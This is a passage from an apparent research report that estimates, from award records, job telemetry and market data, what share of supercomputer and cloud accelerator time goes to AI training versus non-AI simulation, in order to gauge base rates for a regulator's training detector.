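EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and its partner countries, owns JUPITER and paid half of its cost. The German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), which lists about 24,000 GPUs in the machine. EuroHPC also allocates 50% of the machine's time, and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing (GCS), an alliance of Germany's three national centres, allocates the other 50%, according to 2024 slides from JSC, the Jülich centre that runs JUPITER.

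If all 24,000 GPUs ran all year, they would provide about 210 million GPU-hours, or 105 million for each half-year. Maintenance and breakdowns reduce this, so the percentages below are slightly too low. A JUPITER node has four GPUs, so one node-hour is four GPU-hours.

### The Gauss AI Compute Competition

In January 2025, German federal and state ministries opened a competition for time on JUPITER to develop new generative AI models. Researchers at German institutions could apply, as could public bodies and companies working with those institutions, according to AIwire's *JUPITER Supercomputer to Power AI Research in New Gauss AI Compute Competition* (2025). The competition offered about 15 million GPU-hours, equal to 26 days on the whole machine. That is about 7% of JUPITER's time for a year, or 14% of the German half.

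The sources give different periods for the competition's computing time. FAU's *Gauss AI Compute Competition opened* (2025) gives six months, from May to October 2025, over which the competition would use 14% of the whole machine. The state ministry, MKW NRW (2025), spread the same hours over a year from May. The six-month plan can't have been followed, because the first ten winners were announced only in late November, so a yearly average is safer.

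Based on their descriptions, most of the winners plan to train models. Lamarr Institute's *JUPITER selects first AI projects* (2025) describes one project that generates first-person video from a person's body movements. MCML's *Almut Sophia Koepke Awarded Gauss AI Compute Grant for Omni-Modal AI Research* (2025) describes a model that combines several types of data, and MCML's *Gauss AI Compute Grant Supports Matthias Niessner's MeshFoundation Project* (2025) describes one for three-dimensional shapes. The Lamarr Institute's announcement doesn't list hours for individual projects, but an equal split among ten would give each 1.5 million GPU-hours.

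Some scientific users have awards on a similar scale. GCS gave the European weather centre ECMWF 414,000 node-hours, or about 1.7 million GPU-hours, for a global weather forecasting project. Two other grants listed in ECMWF's *Reaching JUPITER* bring its total to about 4.3 million GPU-hours, more than a quarter of the AI competition's total. ECMWF also develops AI forecasting models, so some of that time may not be for simulation.

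### EuroHPC's AI tracks

EuroHPC has two access tracks reserved for AI. One serves companies, mostly small ones, through its AI Factories, which are support centres built around supercomputers. This track can receive up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of machine time. The other, AI for Science, can receive up to 25%, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). EuroHPC's share of JUPITER is half, so if these limits applied evenly to every machine, they would come to 15% and 12.5% of JUPITER's total time.

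These limits are much less informative than the Gauss competition's 15 million hours because they are only maximums. If few suitable companies apply, the industrial track can use far less than 30%, and EuroHPC can give the time to someone else. Similarly, the maximum for an AI track doesn't establish a minimum AI share, which requires hours that EuroHPC has awarded or firmly set aside.

The AI for Science call may currently account for none of JUPITER's computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), still open in December 2026, lists LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina as the available machines, but not JUPITER.

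The industrial track has three levels, from quick trials for beginners to a "Large Scale" level for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Fifty thousand GPU-hours is about 0.02% of JUPITER's annual total, so filling 15% of the machine would take about 630 projects of that size. However, a single large training run could use as many GPU-hours as hundreds of these projects.

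Companies had no access to JUPITER for several months after its launch, according to TechCentral.ie's *Red tape and complex funding model leave Germany’s Jupiter supercomputer underused* (2026), which summarises reporting by the newspaper Handelsblatt. One exception was Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, which applied through EU-wide channels. The article also says that EU state aid rules limit commercial use to 20% of yearly capacity. That limit applies to commercial use rather than to AI, since a university can train a language model and a car maker can run crash simulations.

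The AI work that reaches JUPITER's main GPUs may lean towards training. Jülich plans to run the AI Factory's inference on a separate module called JARVIS, according to heise online's *JUPITER*. The main machine would then run fewer jobs that use AI without training it, which are among the jobs a training detector is most likely to misclassify.

By November 2024, EuroHPC's AI track had received only 1 million of the about 90 million node-hours awarded across EuroHPC's machines, according to *State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls* (Guerreiro, 2024). The comparison is a bit unfair because the AI track began in April 2024, while the others had been running since 2021 and 2022. Still, the AI track's limit at the time was already 20% of the time on machines with AI accelerators, according to *Compute for Good*.

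### Why the reserved time gives no ceiling

The other 89 million node-hours went through EuroHPC's two general programmes, Regular and Extreme Scale. Extreme Scale handles the largest requests, covers JUPITER and is open to all fields. It sorts applicants into academic, industry and public-sector tracks (LUMI, *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*), so a university team training a language model competes in the same track as one simulating galaxies. GCS also invites both AI and simulation projects to its general call, according to Scientific Computing World's *Gauss Centre opens call for large-scale supercomputing projects*.

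| Route to time on JUPITER | Who can use it | Certain to go to AI | Most that could go to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss AI competition | German teams developing generative models | 7% | 7% |
| EuroHPC industrial AI track | Companies, mostly small | 0% | 15% |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Researchers using AI | 0% | 0% unless EuroHPC adds JUPITER |
| General calls | All fields | 0% | All the remaining time |

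The percentages are shares of the whole machine's time over a year, and the 7% assumes that the winners use their hours. The rules alone therefore allow an AI share from 7% to nearly 100%.

Assuming that the general calls' mix of work falls between those of the INCITE awards on Frontier and Aurora gives a narrower estimate. If the industrial track takes no time and the general calls resemble Frontier's awards, training projects get about 14% of JUPITER's time and all AI projects about 26%. If the industrial track takes its full 15%, all of it for training, and the general calls resemble Aurora's awards, those shares rise to 36% and 57%. Across these two cases, projects without AI would get between 43% and 74% of the time.

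These figures are rough because European reviewers may favour AI more or less than American ones do, and because Aurora's mix depends heavily on one very large language model project. Labelling the projects in EuroHPC's general awards one by one could improve the estimate. EuroHPC's board approved another round of Extreme Scale projects in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*.

EuroHPC also gives time to particular scientific programmes, such as Destination Earth, an EU project to build detailed models of the planet's climate and weather. Destination Earth used about 4.2 million GPU node-hours on EuroHPC machines between 2023 and 2025, according to slides from ECMWF. That is about four times what the AI track had awarded by November 2024. Commitments like this limit how far AI could displace simulation, though Destination Earth also uses some machine learning.

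### Leonardo, LUMI and Alps

Leonardo, run by the Italian centre Cineca, is a general-purpose machine with 13,824 GPUs. Cineca's *Hardware Utilization* reports that the largest part of the centre's computing allocations in 2025 went to projects "studying or making use of AI and Machine Learning tools". This is the strongest official evidence that AI can be the largest use of a mixed European facility.

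Cineca's AI category is closer to all AI use than to training projects alone. AI may have been the largest of many categories without reaching half of the total. The figures cover all of Cineca's clusters, including some without GPUs, and they describe awarded time. Average utilisation was about 73%, so AI's share of the hours used could be different.

Leonardo also shows why time reserved for AI is a poor guide to AI's total use. According to Guerreiro, EuroHPC's AI track offered 545,865 node-hours on Leonardo's GPU nodes at a November 2024 deadline. Leonardo has 3,456 of these four-GPU nodes, which could provide about 30 million node-hours a year. EuroHPC planned six deadlines for 2025, and six offers of that size would be 11% of Leonardo's yearly capacity. An 11% share probably wouldn't have made AI Cineca's largest category, so many AI projects probably got their time through other calls.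 This is not certain, because EuroHPC raised its limits for AI in 2025.

LUMI divides its time between EuroHPC and the countries that helped pay for it, so one body's awards cover only part of the machine's use. Finland's 2026 awards from its own share went to sixteen projects in fields from space science to linguistics, according to LUMI. They include simulations of axions, particles that might make up dark matter, and AI that looks for patterns in images of tumours. These few examples aren't enough to calculate the shares of time that go to simulation and AI.

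For Alps, the Swiss centre CSCS publishes the hours that researchers actually used, which is better evidence than awards. But it sorts them by scientific field. CSCS's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* gives these totals for its User Lab, the programme for researchers:

| Field | Node-hours used in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 2.69 million | 35% |
| Chemistry and materials | 2.20 million | 29% |
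| Earth and environmental science | 1.46 million | 19% |
| Mechanics and engineering | 0.56 million | 7% |
| Life science | 0.54 million | 7% |
| Computer science | 0.13 million | 2% |

The 2% for computer science doesn't measure the AI share. All four INCITE training projects on Frontier deal with biology, medicine or fluid flow, so a table like this could place every one of them in another field. A chemist who trains a force model also counts under chemistry. The table also leaves out users outside the User Lab, so it would miss any large AI programme with its own arrangement.

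The large shares of physics, chemistry and earth science suggest that simulation dominates the User Lab, since these fields have long depended on it. But the table is compatible with different shares for AI-using projects. If they took all of the hours in computer science and a fifth of the hours in every other field, their share would be about 21%. If they took half of the hours in the other fields, it would be 51%.

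| Machine | What the published figure measures | What it implies about AI |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | GPU-hours set aside for a competition | At least 7% of a year's time, if the winners use it |
| Leonardo and Cineca's other clusters | Awarded time, with AI projects as a category | AI projects got more than any other category |
| LUMI | Descriptions of Finland's awards | Both AI and simulation, in unknown proportions |
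| Alps | Node-hours used, by field | Simulation probably dominates the User Lab |

The AI share probably varies a lot between these machines, with Cineca's well above that of the Alps User Lab, but subtracting one published figure from another would not give a meaningful difference. A machine built mainly for AI research, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, should have a higher share than any of the four.

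## Shares inferred from the jobs that actually ran

The best public evidence from job records, rather than proposals, comes from Perlmutter, a supercomputer in Berkeley, California. In one month of records, about 64% of its GPU jobs used double-precision arithmetic, which is common in simulation and rare in AI. Roughly 10% to 15% looked like neural networks. No published measurement from Perlmutter or Frontier separates training from everything else.

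### What a facility records

The scheduler's log records each job's user, project, number of nodes, requested time, and start and end times, and often the program's name. Hardware counters record every few seconds how busy each part of a chip is. Some centres also log the software libraries that each job loads. A job that loads PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks, probably involves AI.

Perlmutter's counter readings include a time and a node but no job number, so researchers have to use the scheduler's log to work out which job was running on that node at that time.

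Even the number of jobs depends on how one counts job arrays, which are single requests that start many copies of a program. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) counts each copy as a job, which gives 7.1 million jobs in 26 days on a Harvard cluster with 1,611 active users. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs for someone, accounted for a minority of those users but a substantial share of the jobs. A chemist who starts using an agent may submit many more jobs while doing the same chemistry, so job counts from before 2026 could soon be out of date.

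### Perlmutter in March 2025

Perlmutter belongs to NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, and has 1,792 GPU nodes with four Nvidia A100 GPUs in each. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues, 2025) matched a month of Perlmutter's counter readings, taken every 10 seconds, to the jobs that produced them. It covered 75,703 jobs, after excluding those run by NERSC staff, those shorter than three minutes and those whose GPUs were busy less than 1% of the time.

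The filters probably removed more than half of the jobs. Oztop, Kulkarni and colleagues studied the same month in *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) and found that one simulation program, VASP, accounted for at least 20.2% of all GPU jobs. They had counter readings for 32,322 VASP jobs. If VASP's share was close to 20.2%, users submitted at least 160,000 GPU jobs that month. A training detector applied to every job would also have to handle the short ones.

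Of the jobs that Cankur and colleagues kept, 85% ran on a single node, for about 55 minutes on average. Jobs of most larger sizes averaged around two hours. The 64,183 single-node jobs therefore used about 59,000 node-hours, while the GPU nodes could have supplied 1.3 million over the month. If the nodes were busy for at least half of that time, the single-node jobs accounted for less than a tenth of the node-hours used.

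An A100 has separate units for different kinds of arithmetic. Double precision stores each number in 64 bits, single precision in 32 and half precision in 16. Simulations often need double precision to keep rounding errors from building up, while neural networks usually work well with less. There are also tensor units, which multiply small matrices, the main operation in a neural network. Cankur and colleagues sorted the jobs by the units they used:

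| Units used | Jobs | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision only | 33,675 | 44% |
| Tensor and double precision | 13,721 | 18% |
| Single precision only | 4,485 | 6% |
| Tensor only | 4,463 | 6% |
| Tensor and single precision | 2,694 | 4% |
| All other jobs | 16,665 | 22% |

The totals for each unit show that nearly all the jobs in the last row did not use any unit enough to count. Only 178 jobs used the half-precision unit.

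### Why tensor use is not an AI share

About 28% of the jobs used tensor units, but this is not the AI share. The tensor units of an A100 also do double-precision arithmetic, so simulations with a lot of matrix algebra use them. Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, ran several standard test programs on the same type of GPU. BerkeleyGW, the quantum-mechanics code that also runs on Aurora, used the tensor units in double precision to invert matrices. So did MILC, which simulates quarks, for part of its work.

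A job also counted as "using" a unit if the unit was active for as little as 0.5% of the running time, or about 18 seconds per hour. The tensor group can therefore include a simulation that briefly calls a matrix routine, or a job that simulates for an hour and then runs a small neural network on the results.

Austin and colleagues tested only one training program, DeepCAM, which learns to recognise weather patterns in climate simulations. It was also the only program they tested that never used double precision. This suggests that a better rule would be to count jobs that used tensor units without double precision. The two groups in the table that fit this rule contain 7,157 jobs, or 9% of the total. Adding the jobs that used only single precision, some of which may have run older or smaller neural networks, raises this to 15%.

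A more cautious upper estimate is 36%, the share of jobs that didn't use double precision. Most of these are the jobs that barely used any arithmetic unit. Some could be training runs that spent most of their time waiting for data, or tests that used one GPU out of four. A job on Perlmutter gets a whole node even if it needs only one GPU, and 12% of single-node jobs left the other three idle. Since the activity figures are averages over all four GPUs, the figure for such a job is only a quarter of the activity of the GPU it used.

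The 36% isn't a strict limit, because it excludes any training program that prepares its data in double precision. All of these estimates combine training with inference, so training's share of jobs is probably lower than 15%.

These are also shares of jobs rather than GPU-hours. The tensor-only jobs kept their GPUs busy 20% of the time on average, the lowest of the five named groups, so many may have been short experiments. But a few large training runs in the same group could have used more GPU-hours than all the experiments together.

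### Counting operations instead of jobs

Large jobs get more weight in a count of arithmetic operations. Austin and colleagues made one for July 2024, with readings every second from more than 135,000 jobs. They multiplied the activity of each unit by its top speed and added up the results:

| Unit | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| Single precision | 35.9% |
| Double precision | 33.4% |
| Tensor | 30.2% |
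| Half precision | 0.5% |

They concluded that about two thirds of all operations were in double precision and that half precision was rare. This would suggest that the machine runs mostly simulation and very little modern AI.

However, the two thirds includes all tensor operations, and the counters don't record their precision. Austin and colleagues inferred that it was mostly double, partly because the half-precision unit was hardly active, whereas DeepCAM uses both that unit and the tensor unit. They also reasoned that certain low-precision tensor formats are presumably rare in simulation, but this assumes that the work is simulation, so it can't help show how much of the work is AI. Without the inference, the double-precision share could be anywhere from 33% to 64%.

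A small amount of AI could also change the operation count a lot, because the tensor units of an A100 are up to 16 times as fast in half precision as in double precision. If a tenth of the tensor activity was really half-precision AI, half precision would account for about a third of all operations and double precision for about 42%. The GPUs would still have spent little of their time on AI, and time matters more than the operation count for a detector that reads the chips at regular intervals.

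The count also covers only the GPUs with 40 GB of memory. Perlmutter has another 256 nodes with 80 GB GPUs, which people training large models have good reason to request. About 15% of the readings were unusable because all the arithmetic counters showed exactly zero, which happened even when the GPUs were known to be working.

In both Perlmutter studies, double precision is very common. The studies differ on single precision, which supplied 36% of the operations in 2024 but was used in only 11% of the jobs in 2025. The mix of work may have changed in eight months, or a few large jobs may do most of the single-precision arithmetic.

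### Names of programs and libraries

A program's name can show that a job is a simulation even when its counter readings don't. VASP calculates the behaviour of electrons and atoms from quantum mechanics, so the 20.2% is a direct count of simulation jobs that doesn't depend on guesses about precision. But the 32,322 VASP jobs with counter readings used only about 5,480 node-hours, or roughly 10 minutes each on one node. This total is 0.4% of what the GPU nodes could supply in a month. VASP's full share of the time was higher, since Oztop and colleagues didn't have readings for every job. Still, the most common program on a machine can account for a much smaller share of its time than of its jobs.

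NERSC logs the libraries that users' Python programs import, including AI libraries. *AI Software Usage at NERSC* (Farrell, Subramanian and Bhimji, 2024) reports more than 1,000 PyTorch users between May and November 2024, about a tenth of the centre's more than 10,000 users. The number of people using the logged AI libraries had grown more than thirtyfold since 2017.

This is a count of people, so someone who imported PyTorch once for a tutorial counts as much as someone who trained models on 500 GPUs all summer. The log also misses some jobs that reach their time limit. That shouldn't change the number of people much, because most of them will have had other jobs that finished normally. It would affect a total of hours more, because people often let a long training run hit the limit and then continue it from a saved copy. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports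 that 34% of jobs on a university GPU cluster ended by running out of time.

NERSC also surveys its users every two years. In the 2024 survey, which drew over 200 responses, most uses of AI involved training a model from scratch. People keen on AI were probably more likely to answer, and the survey also covers their work on other machines. Still, it suggests that a fair number of the PyTorch users train models as well as run finished ones.

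### A cluster with labelled jobs

Lisa, a Dutch national cluster run by the computing centre SURF, is one of the few systems with published shares for machine learning. Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*, give these figures for July to October 2022:

| | Machine learning | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs submitted | 9.3% | 90.7% |
| Running time | 16.8% | 83.2% |
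| Energy | 38.7% | 61.3% |

Machine learning's share of energy is four times its share of jobs. These figures are now out of date, because the number of such jobs on Lisa rose from 320 a day in 2020 to 618 a day in 2022, and AI has spread much further since.

The labels are also indirect. Chu and colleagues counted a job as machine learning if it ran on one of Lisa's 51 GPU nodes, and as other work if it ran on one of the 287 nodes without GPUs. They justify this with the centre's library logs, according to which over 90% of the GPU jobs were machine learning. But the libraries they give as examples are PyTorch and CUDA, and simulations also use CUDA, which is Nvidia's general software for programming GPUs, so the true figure may be lower.

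The 9.3% is the wrong figure for a training detector, because almost all of the other jobs ran on nodes without accelerators, which the detector wouldn't monitor. On the nodes it did monitor, machine learning would make up as much as 90% of the jobs. This is the reverse of Perlmutter, probably partly because Lisa's GPUs were consumer models that are slow in double precision, so people had little reason to run conventional simulations on them. The 90% also includes inference, because Chu and colleagues treat machine learning as a single category.

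### Jobs on Frontier

Published job data for Frontier are good on numbers and sizes but don't label AI. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) gives daily statistics for 183 days from September 2023 to March 2024:

| | Lowest day | Average day | Highest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 32 | 1,575 | 5,157 |
| Average nodes per job | 39 | 268 | 5,441 |
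| Average running time | 17 minutes | 39 minutes | 101 minutes |

Jobs on Frontier used at most 144 node-hours on average, which is the machine's daily capacity of about 227,000 node-hours divided by the number of jobs per day. Multiplying the three averages gives about 274,000 node-hours per day, more than Frontier can supply. The product is too high because the average of 268 nodes per job is an average of daily averages. A day with 32 huge jobs counts as much as a day with 5,157 small ones, so 268 nodes is too high for a typical job.

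Many jobs are much smaller than that. On 18 January 2024, 400 of the 1,238 jobs ran on one node, while four runs of a speed test used 9,216 nodes each.

Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, used a list of 331,640 Frontier jobs from 2024, or about 900 a day. The list excludes single-node jobs, which are typically short tests or interactive sessions, and all jobs outside INCITE and ALCC. The two sources are fairly consistent. If a third of the 1,575 daily jobs ran on one node, as on that day in January, about 1,070 ran on more than one, and INCITE and ALCC would account for about 85% of these multi-node jobs. A detector that ignored single-node jobs would have about a third fewer jobs to classify and would miss very little of the machine's computing.

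Frontier's time limits also affect the job count. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (Karimi, Maiterth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a job on 91 nodes or fewer can run for at most two hours, and that even the largest jobs have to stop after 12 hours. Training a model on 64 nodes for two days therefore takes at least 24 jobs. A long simulation on 64 nodes has to be split in the same way, so the limits shouldn't favour either, but they make one piece of research look like many. Requested times can't replace measured ones, because the average job in the list used by Graziani and colleagues ran for less than half as long as the average request.

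A few users can also submit most of the jobs. On Summit, Frontier's predecessor, 29 users (about 1.4% of the total) submitted more than half of all jobs, according to *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (2022). If Frontier is similar, the training share of its jobs could change noticeably when one heavy user finishes a project.

### Power by scientific field

Karimi and colleagues also measured the power draw of Frontier's GPUs over three months. They divided the GPU-hours into ranges and used test programs to work out what the chips were probably doing in each:

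| Power per GPU | Likely activity | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 watts | Waiting for data, the network or storage | 29.8% |
| 200 to 420 watts | Limited by memory | 49.5% |
| 420 to 560 watts | Limited by arithmetic | 19.5% |
| Above 560 watts | Short bursts at extra speed | 1.1% |

They then compared scientific fields, which they identified from the first letters of each project's code. Of the eight fields they show in detail, two ran mainly at high power, two at low power and two in the middle, and two moved between ranges. Jobs in the same field tend to run similar programs, so a field often has a recognisable power pattern.

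Neither a field's code nor the field totals for Alps reveal the AI share. The power ranges help little, because a simulation that does a lot of arithmetic can draw as much power as a training run, and a training run that keeps waiting for data can draw as little as a badly tuned simulation. The measurements do show that power draw varies a great deal between fields, which is one reason to expect a detector's error rate to vary between them too.

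### Agreement with the award tallies

The job records broadly support the award data, which show that most of the work on general research machines is simulation. Projects without AI received 79% of the 2026 INCITE time on Frontier and 55% on Aurora. On Perlmutter, 64% of jobs used double precision. These are different quantities on different machines, so they can't be compared precisely.

The 9% to 15% of Perlmutter jobs that look like neural networks is lower than the share of INCITE time that went to AI-using projects, which was 21% on Frontier and 45% on Aurora. Much of the gap could arise because the Perlmutter figure counts jobs while the INCITE figures count time. Judging by the Lisa figures, machine learning jobs there ran about twice as long as other jobs. If the same were true on Perlmutter, neural networks would take 17% to 27% of the running time, a range that includes Frontier's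 21%. Award tallies also include the ordinary simulations that AI projects run, so they should be higher than shares measured from the chips.

The training share can't be tested with any of these records. The 7% figure for Frontier comes entirely from project descriptions. It could be wrong by a factor of two without contradicting the job data, which predate the 2026 awards and have no labels for training.

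NERSC is probably in the best position to improve on this, because it has the scheduler's log, the counters and the library log for the same machine. Joining all three would give the GPU-hours of jobs that load PyTorch and use tensor units without double precision. NERSC could then take a random sample of those jobs and ask the users what they were running, to separate training from inference.

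## Non-AI science in commercial clouds and in the world's stock of AI chips

Simulation probably takes up most of Frontier's time, a small part of the accelerator time in commercial clouds, and almost none of the time in a data centre built for AI. Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER together have less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. The shares of training and non-AI science therefore depend heavily on which machines the detector monitors.

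### Which machines the detector watches

A regulator could watch one national laboratory's machine, one cloud provider's customers or every large cluster in a country. If a country's only science machine runs 1,000 jobs, 50 of them training, and its AI data centres run 99,000 jobs, 40,000 of them training, then the training share is 5% on the science machine and 40% across the country.

The number of science jobs wrongly flagged is the same whichever population the regulator considers, because the detector makes mistakes on the same jobs. But a regulator who used the national base rate to judge a flag on the science machine would be far too confident that the flag was correct.

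Even "one cloud provider" can mean different things. Heim and colleagues would include the computing that a company supplies to itself, so that an AI developer can't escape oversight by owning its data centres. Google, for example, says that about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). The other half serves Google's own AI research and products, so including it would lower the share of simulation.

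### Simulation on rented machines

High-performance computing (HPC) is work that needs a supercomputer or a large cluster, which traditionally meant simulation. The market research firms Hyperion Research and Intersect360 Research survey the organisations that do it.

Hyperion's 2024 survey covered about 100 sites. Nossokoff (2025), in *A Random Walk in the Clouds*, reports that AI was the largest type of work by running time and took nearly half of the sites' cloud time. Simulation's share of running time was 61% greater on the sites' own machines than in the cloud.

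AI takes nearly half of the cloud time, so simulation can't take much more than half. If AI is also the largest type of work on the sites' own machines, simulation takes at most 50% of the time there, and so at most 31% in the cloud (50% divided by 1.61).

The 31% figure is probably too high for a cloud provider's accelerators, because the survey left out companies that rent accelerators only for AI and included work on ordinary processors in its running time. *Five Big Questions for HPC-AI in 2025* (Snell, 2025), which draws on Intersect360's surveys, reports that only 32% of installed nodes in this market have accelerators.

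Snell also found that companies run about 24% of their HPC and AI work in public clouds, compared with 8% for universities and 7% for government bodies. An earlier forecast by Hyperion Research (2023) listed biological science and computer-aided engineering, such as simulated crash tests, as the largest areas of cloud spending. So a wrongly flagged simulation in a cloud may well belong to a drug company or a car maker, which is likely to be much less willing than a climate scientist to show an inspector its work.

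Neither firm gives the share of any cloud provider's accelerator time that goes to simulation. The providers are well placed to estimate it, since they have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, as Heim and colleagues point out. Nossokoff and Snell don't cite any such estimate from a provider. Job records from commercial GPU clusters would also be better evidence than surveys, if they label simulation separately.

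### From spending to accelerator time

Nossokoff forecast that HPC users would spend about $12.4 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 29.7% more than in 2024. Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Market Update*, another Hyperion presentation, that spending did grow by 29.7%. They expect it to reach almost $30 billion by 2030.

These totals include AI work, storage and ordinary processors, so on their own they are weak evidence of accelerator time. They are also small compared with the bills of the largest AI developers. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and that Anthropic spent just over 40% as much. The two amounts total about $22.5 billion.

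A rough estimate of simulation's share needs three assumptions:

- Simulation accounts for 31% of HPC users' cloud spending, the same as its highest likely share of running time. This comes to $3.8 billion.
- Either all of that money pays for accelerators, or about a third of it does.
- A dollar buys the same amount of accelerator time for every customer.

Simulation would then get between 5% and 15% of the accelerator time bought by simulation users, OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Both figures are probably too high for the cloud as a whole, because they leave out all other AI customers and because large customers usually negotiate lower prices. Simulation could still have a much higher share at a small provider that specialises in engineering.

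The spending estimates are shaky. In November 2024, *SC24 HPC/AI Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) projected that the cloud would reach 31% of the total HPC market by 2028. Five months later, Nossokoff, from the same firm, put the 2028 share at 23%. Mordor Intelligence's *Cloud High Performance Computing (HPC)* values the cloud HPC market at $35.2 billion for 2025, nearly three times Hyperion's figure, so the two firms must be counting different things. Mordor also estimates that AI training makes up 40% of all cloud HPC computing, up from 15% in 2022, but this is hard to check and deserves little weight.

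### How much of the world's stock the science machines make up

Analysts often compare AI hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts Frontier at 14,566 H100-equivalents. This is lower than its number of accelerators because its chips are slower than an H100 at AI arithmetic.

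The H100 counts for the other two machines, Aurora and JUPITER, rest on assumptions. Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six GPUs each, or 63,744 GPUs. The table counts each as a full H100, which is generous. JUPITER uses the same type of chip as Isambard-AI, and Epoch AI counts each of those chips as about one H100.

| Machine | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | about 38,000 | about 15,000 |
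| Aurora | about 64,000 | at most 64,000 |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | about 24,000 |
| Total | about 126,000 | at most 102,000 or so |

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Installing chips takes time, so Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. The three machines therefore made up at most 0.6% to 0.9% of the computing power in operation.

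The true figure is probably a little lower. Pilz and colleagues describe El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, as the largest known public AI supercomputer, and their figures imply that it has about 44,000 H100-equivalents, so Aurora should have fewer. If Aurora had 44,000, the three machines' share would fall to between 0.5% and 0.7%.

The three machines' share of the world's AI chips is also shrinking quickly. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would leave the three machines with 0.2% to 0.3% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it makes for Google, about 20 times the three machines' combined total.

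### Comparing chips at different precisions

The calculation above mixes two definitions of an H100-equivalent. The Frontier figure compares chips by their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The world total uses 8-bit arithmetic where a chip supports it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so if Frontier's chips are no faster in 8-bit, Frontier is equivalent to only about 7,300 H100s by the 8-bit definition.

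Simulation often needs 64-bit arithmetic, and both measures are poor guides to 64-bit performance. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that has no GPUs. The two perform similarly on a standard 64-bit test, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. The three science machines therefore probably have a larger share of the world's 64-bit computing power than of its AI computing power.

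The number of false alarms depends more on the 126,000 accelerators and the jobs they run than on the 102,000 H100-equivalents, because a detector monitors both slow and fast chips.

### Public and private machines

Simulation also runs on many public machines besides these three. Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies' share of the list's total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in early 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines with both kinds of owner made up the rest.

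The 15% public share is probably too high for the world as a whole. The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it covers public machines better because governments publish more about them. In the extreme case where the list contains every public machine and companies own all the missing capacity, public machines would have only 1.5% to 3% of the world total.

If public machines had between 1.5% and 15% of the world's AI computing power, and projects without AI used between a third and four fifths of the time on those machines, then those projects used between 0.5% and 12% of the world's AI computing power. The range of a third to four fifths comes from Frontier and Aurora, so the estimate assumes that other public machines are similar. Including a machine built for AI research would lower the estimate, and including simulations that companies run would raise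 it slightly.

More recent ownership data also suggest that the public share is small. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI lists three main uses for such companies' chips: renting them to AI companies and other customers, running in-house AI labs, and powering products such as advertising systems. Simulation isn't one of them, though some customers who rent chips run simulations.

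The share of simulation could be much higher in Europe than in the United States. In March 2025, before JUPITER opened, the systems on Pilz and colleagues' list had about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union and 850,000 in the United States. JUPITER's 24,000 would bring the European total to 74,000, and JUPITER, Leonardo and the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5 would make up about 44% of it. Their real share is lower because the list has gaps, but a European regulator watching every large cluster would probably still see a far higher share of simulation than an American regulator would.

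### Training in data centres built for AI

Most work in an AI company's data centre is AI, but much of it isn't training. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for research and development and the other half for inference for its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The share for research and development was larger in 2024.

The research half also includes work other than training. In 2024, OpenAI used most of it for research and experiments rather than for the final training of released models. Many experiments train smaller models, but others run inference to test finished models or generate data. If four fifths of the research half is training, which is a guess, training makes up 40% of OpenAI's computing.

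The mix of work in a single building can differ a lot from the company's average. A company might use one site almost entirely for a large training run and another almost entirely for answering users, and it can switch a site between the two uses.

The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch suggests that much of the rest went to smaller language model companies, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics. A provider that serves these customers would therefore have a lot of AI work, even if it served no leading developer.

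### Three reference populations

The table gives a range and a working value for three kinds of population. All figures are shares of accelerator time.

| Population | Non-AI science | Training | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science machine | 35% to 85%; working value 70% | 5% to 35%; working value 10% | Partly measured, from award records; the rest assumed |
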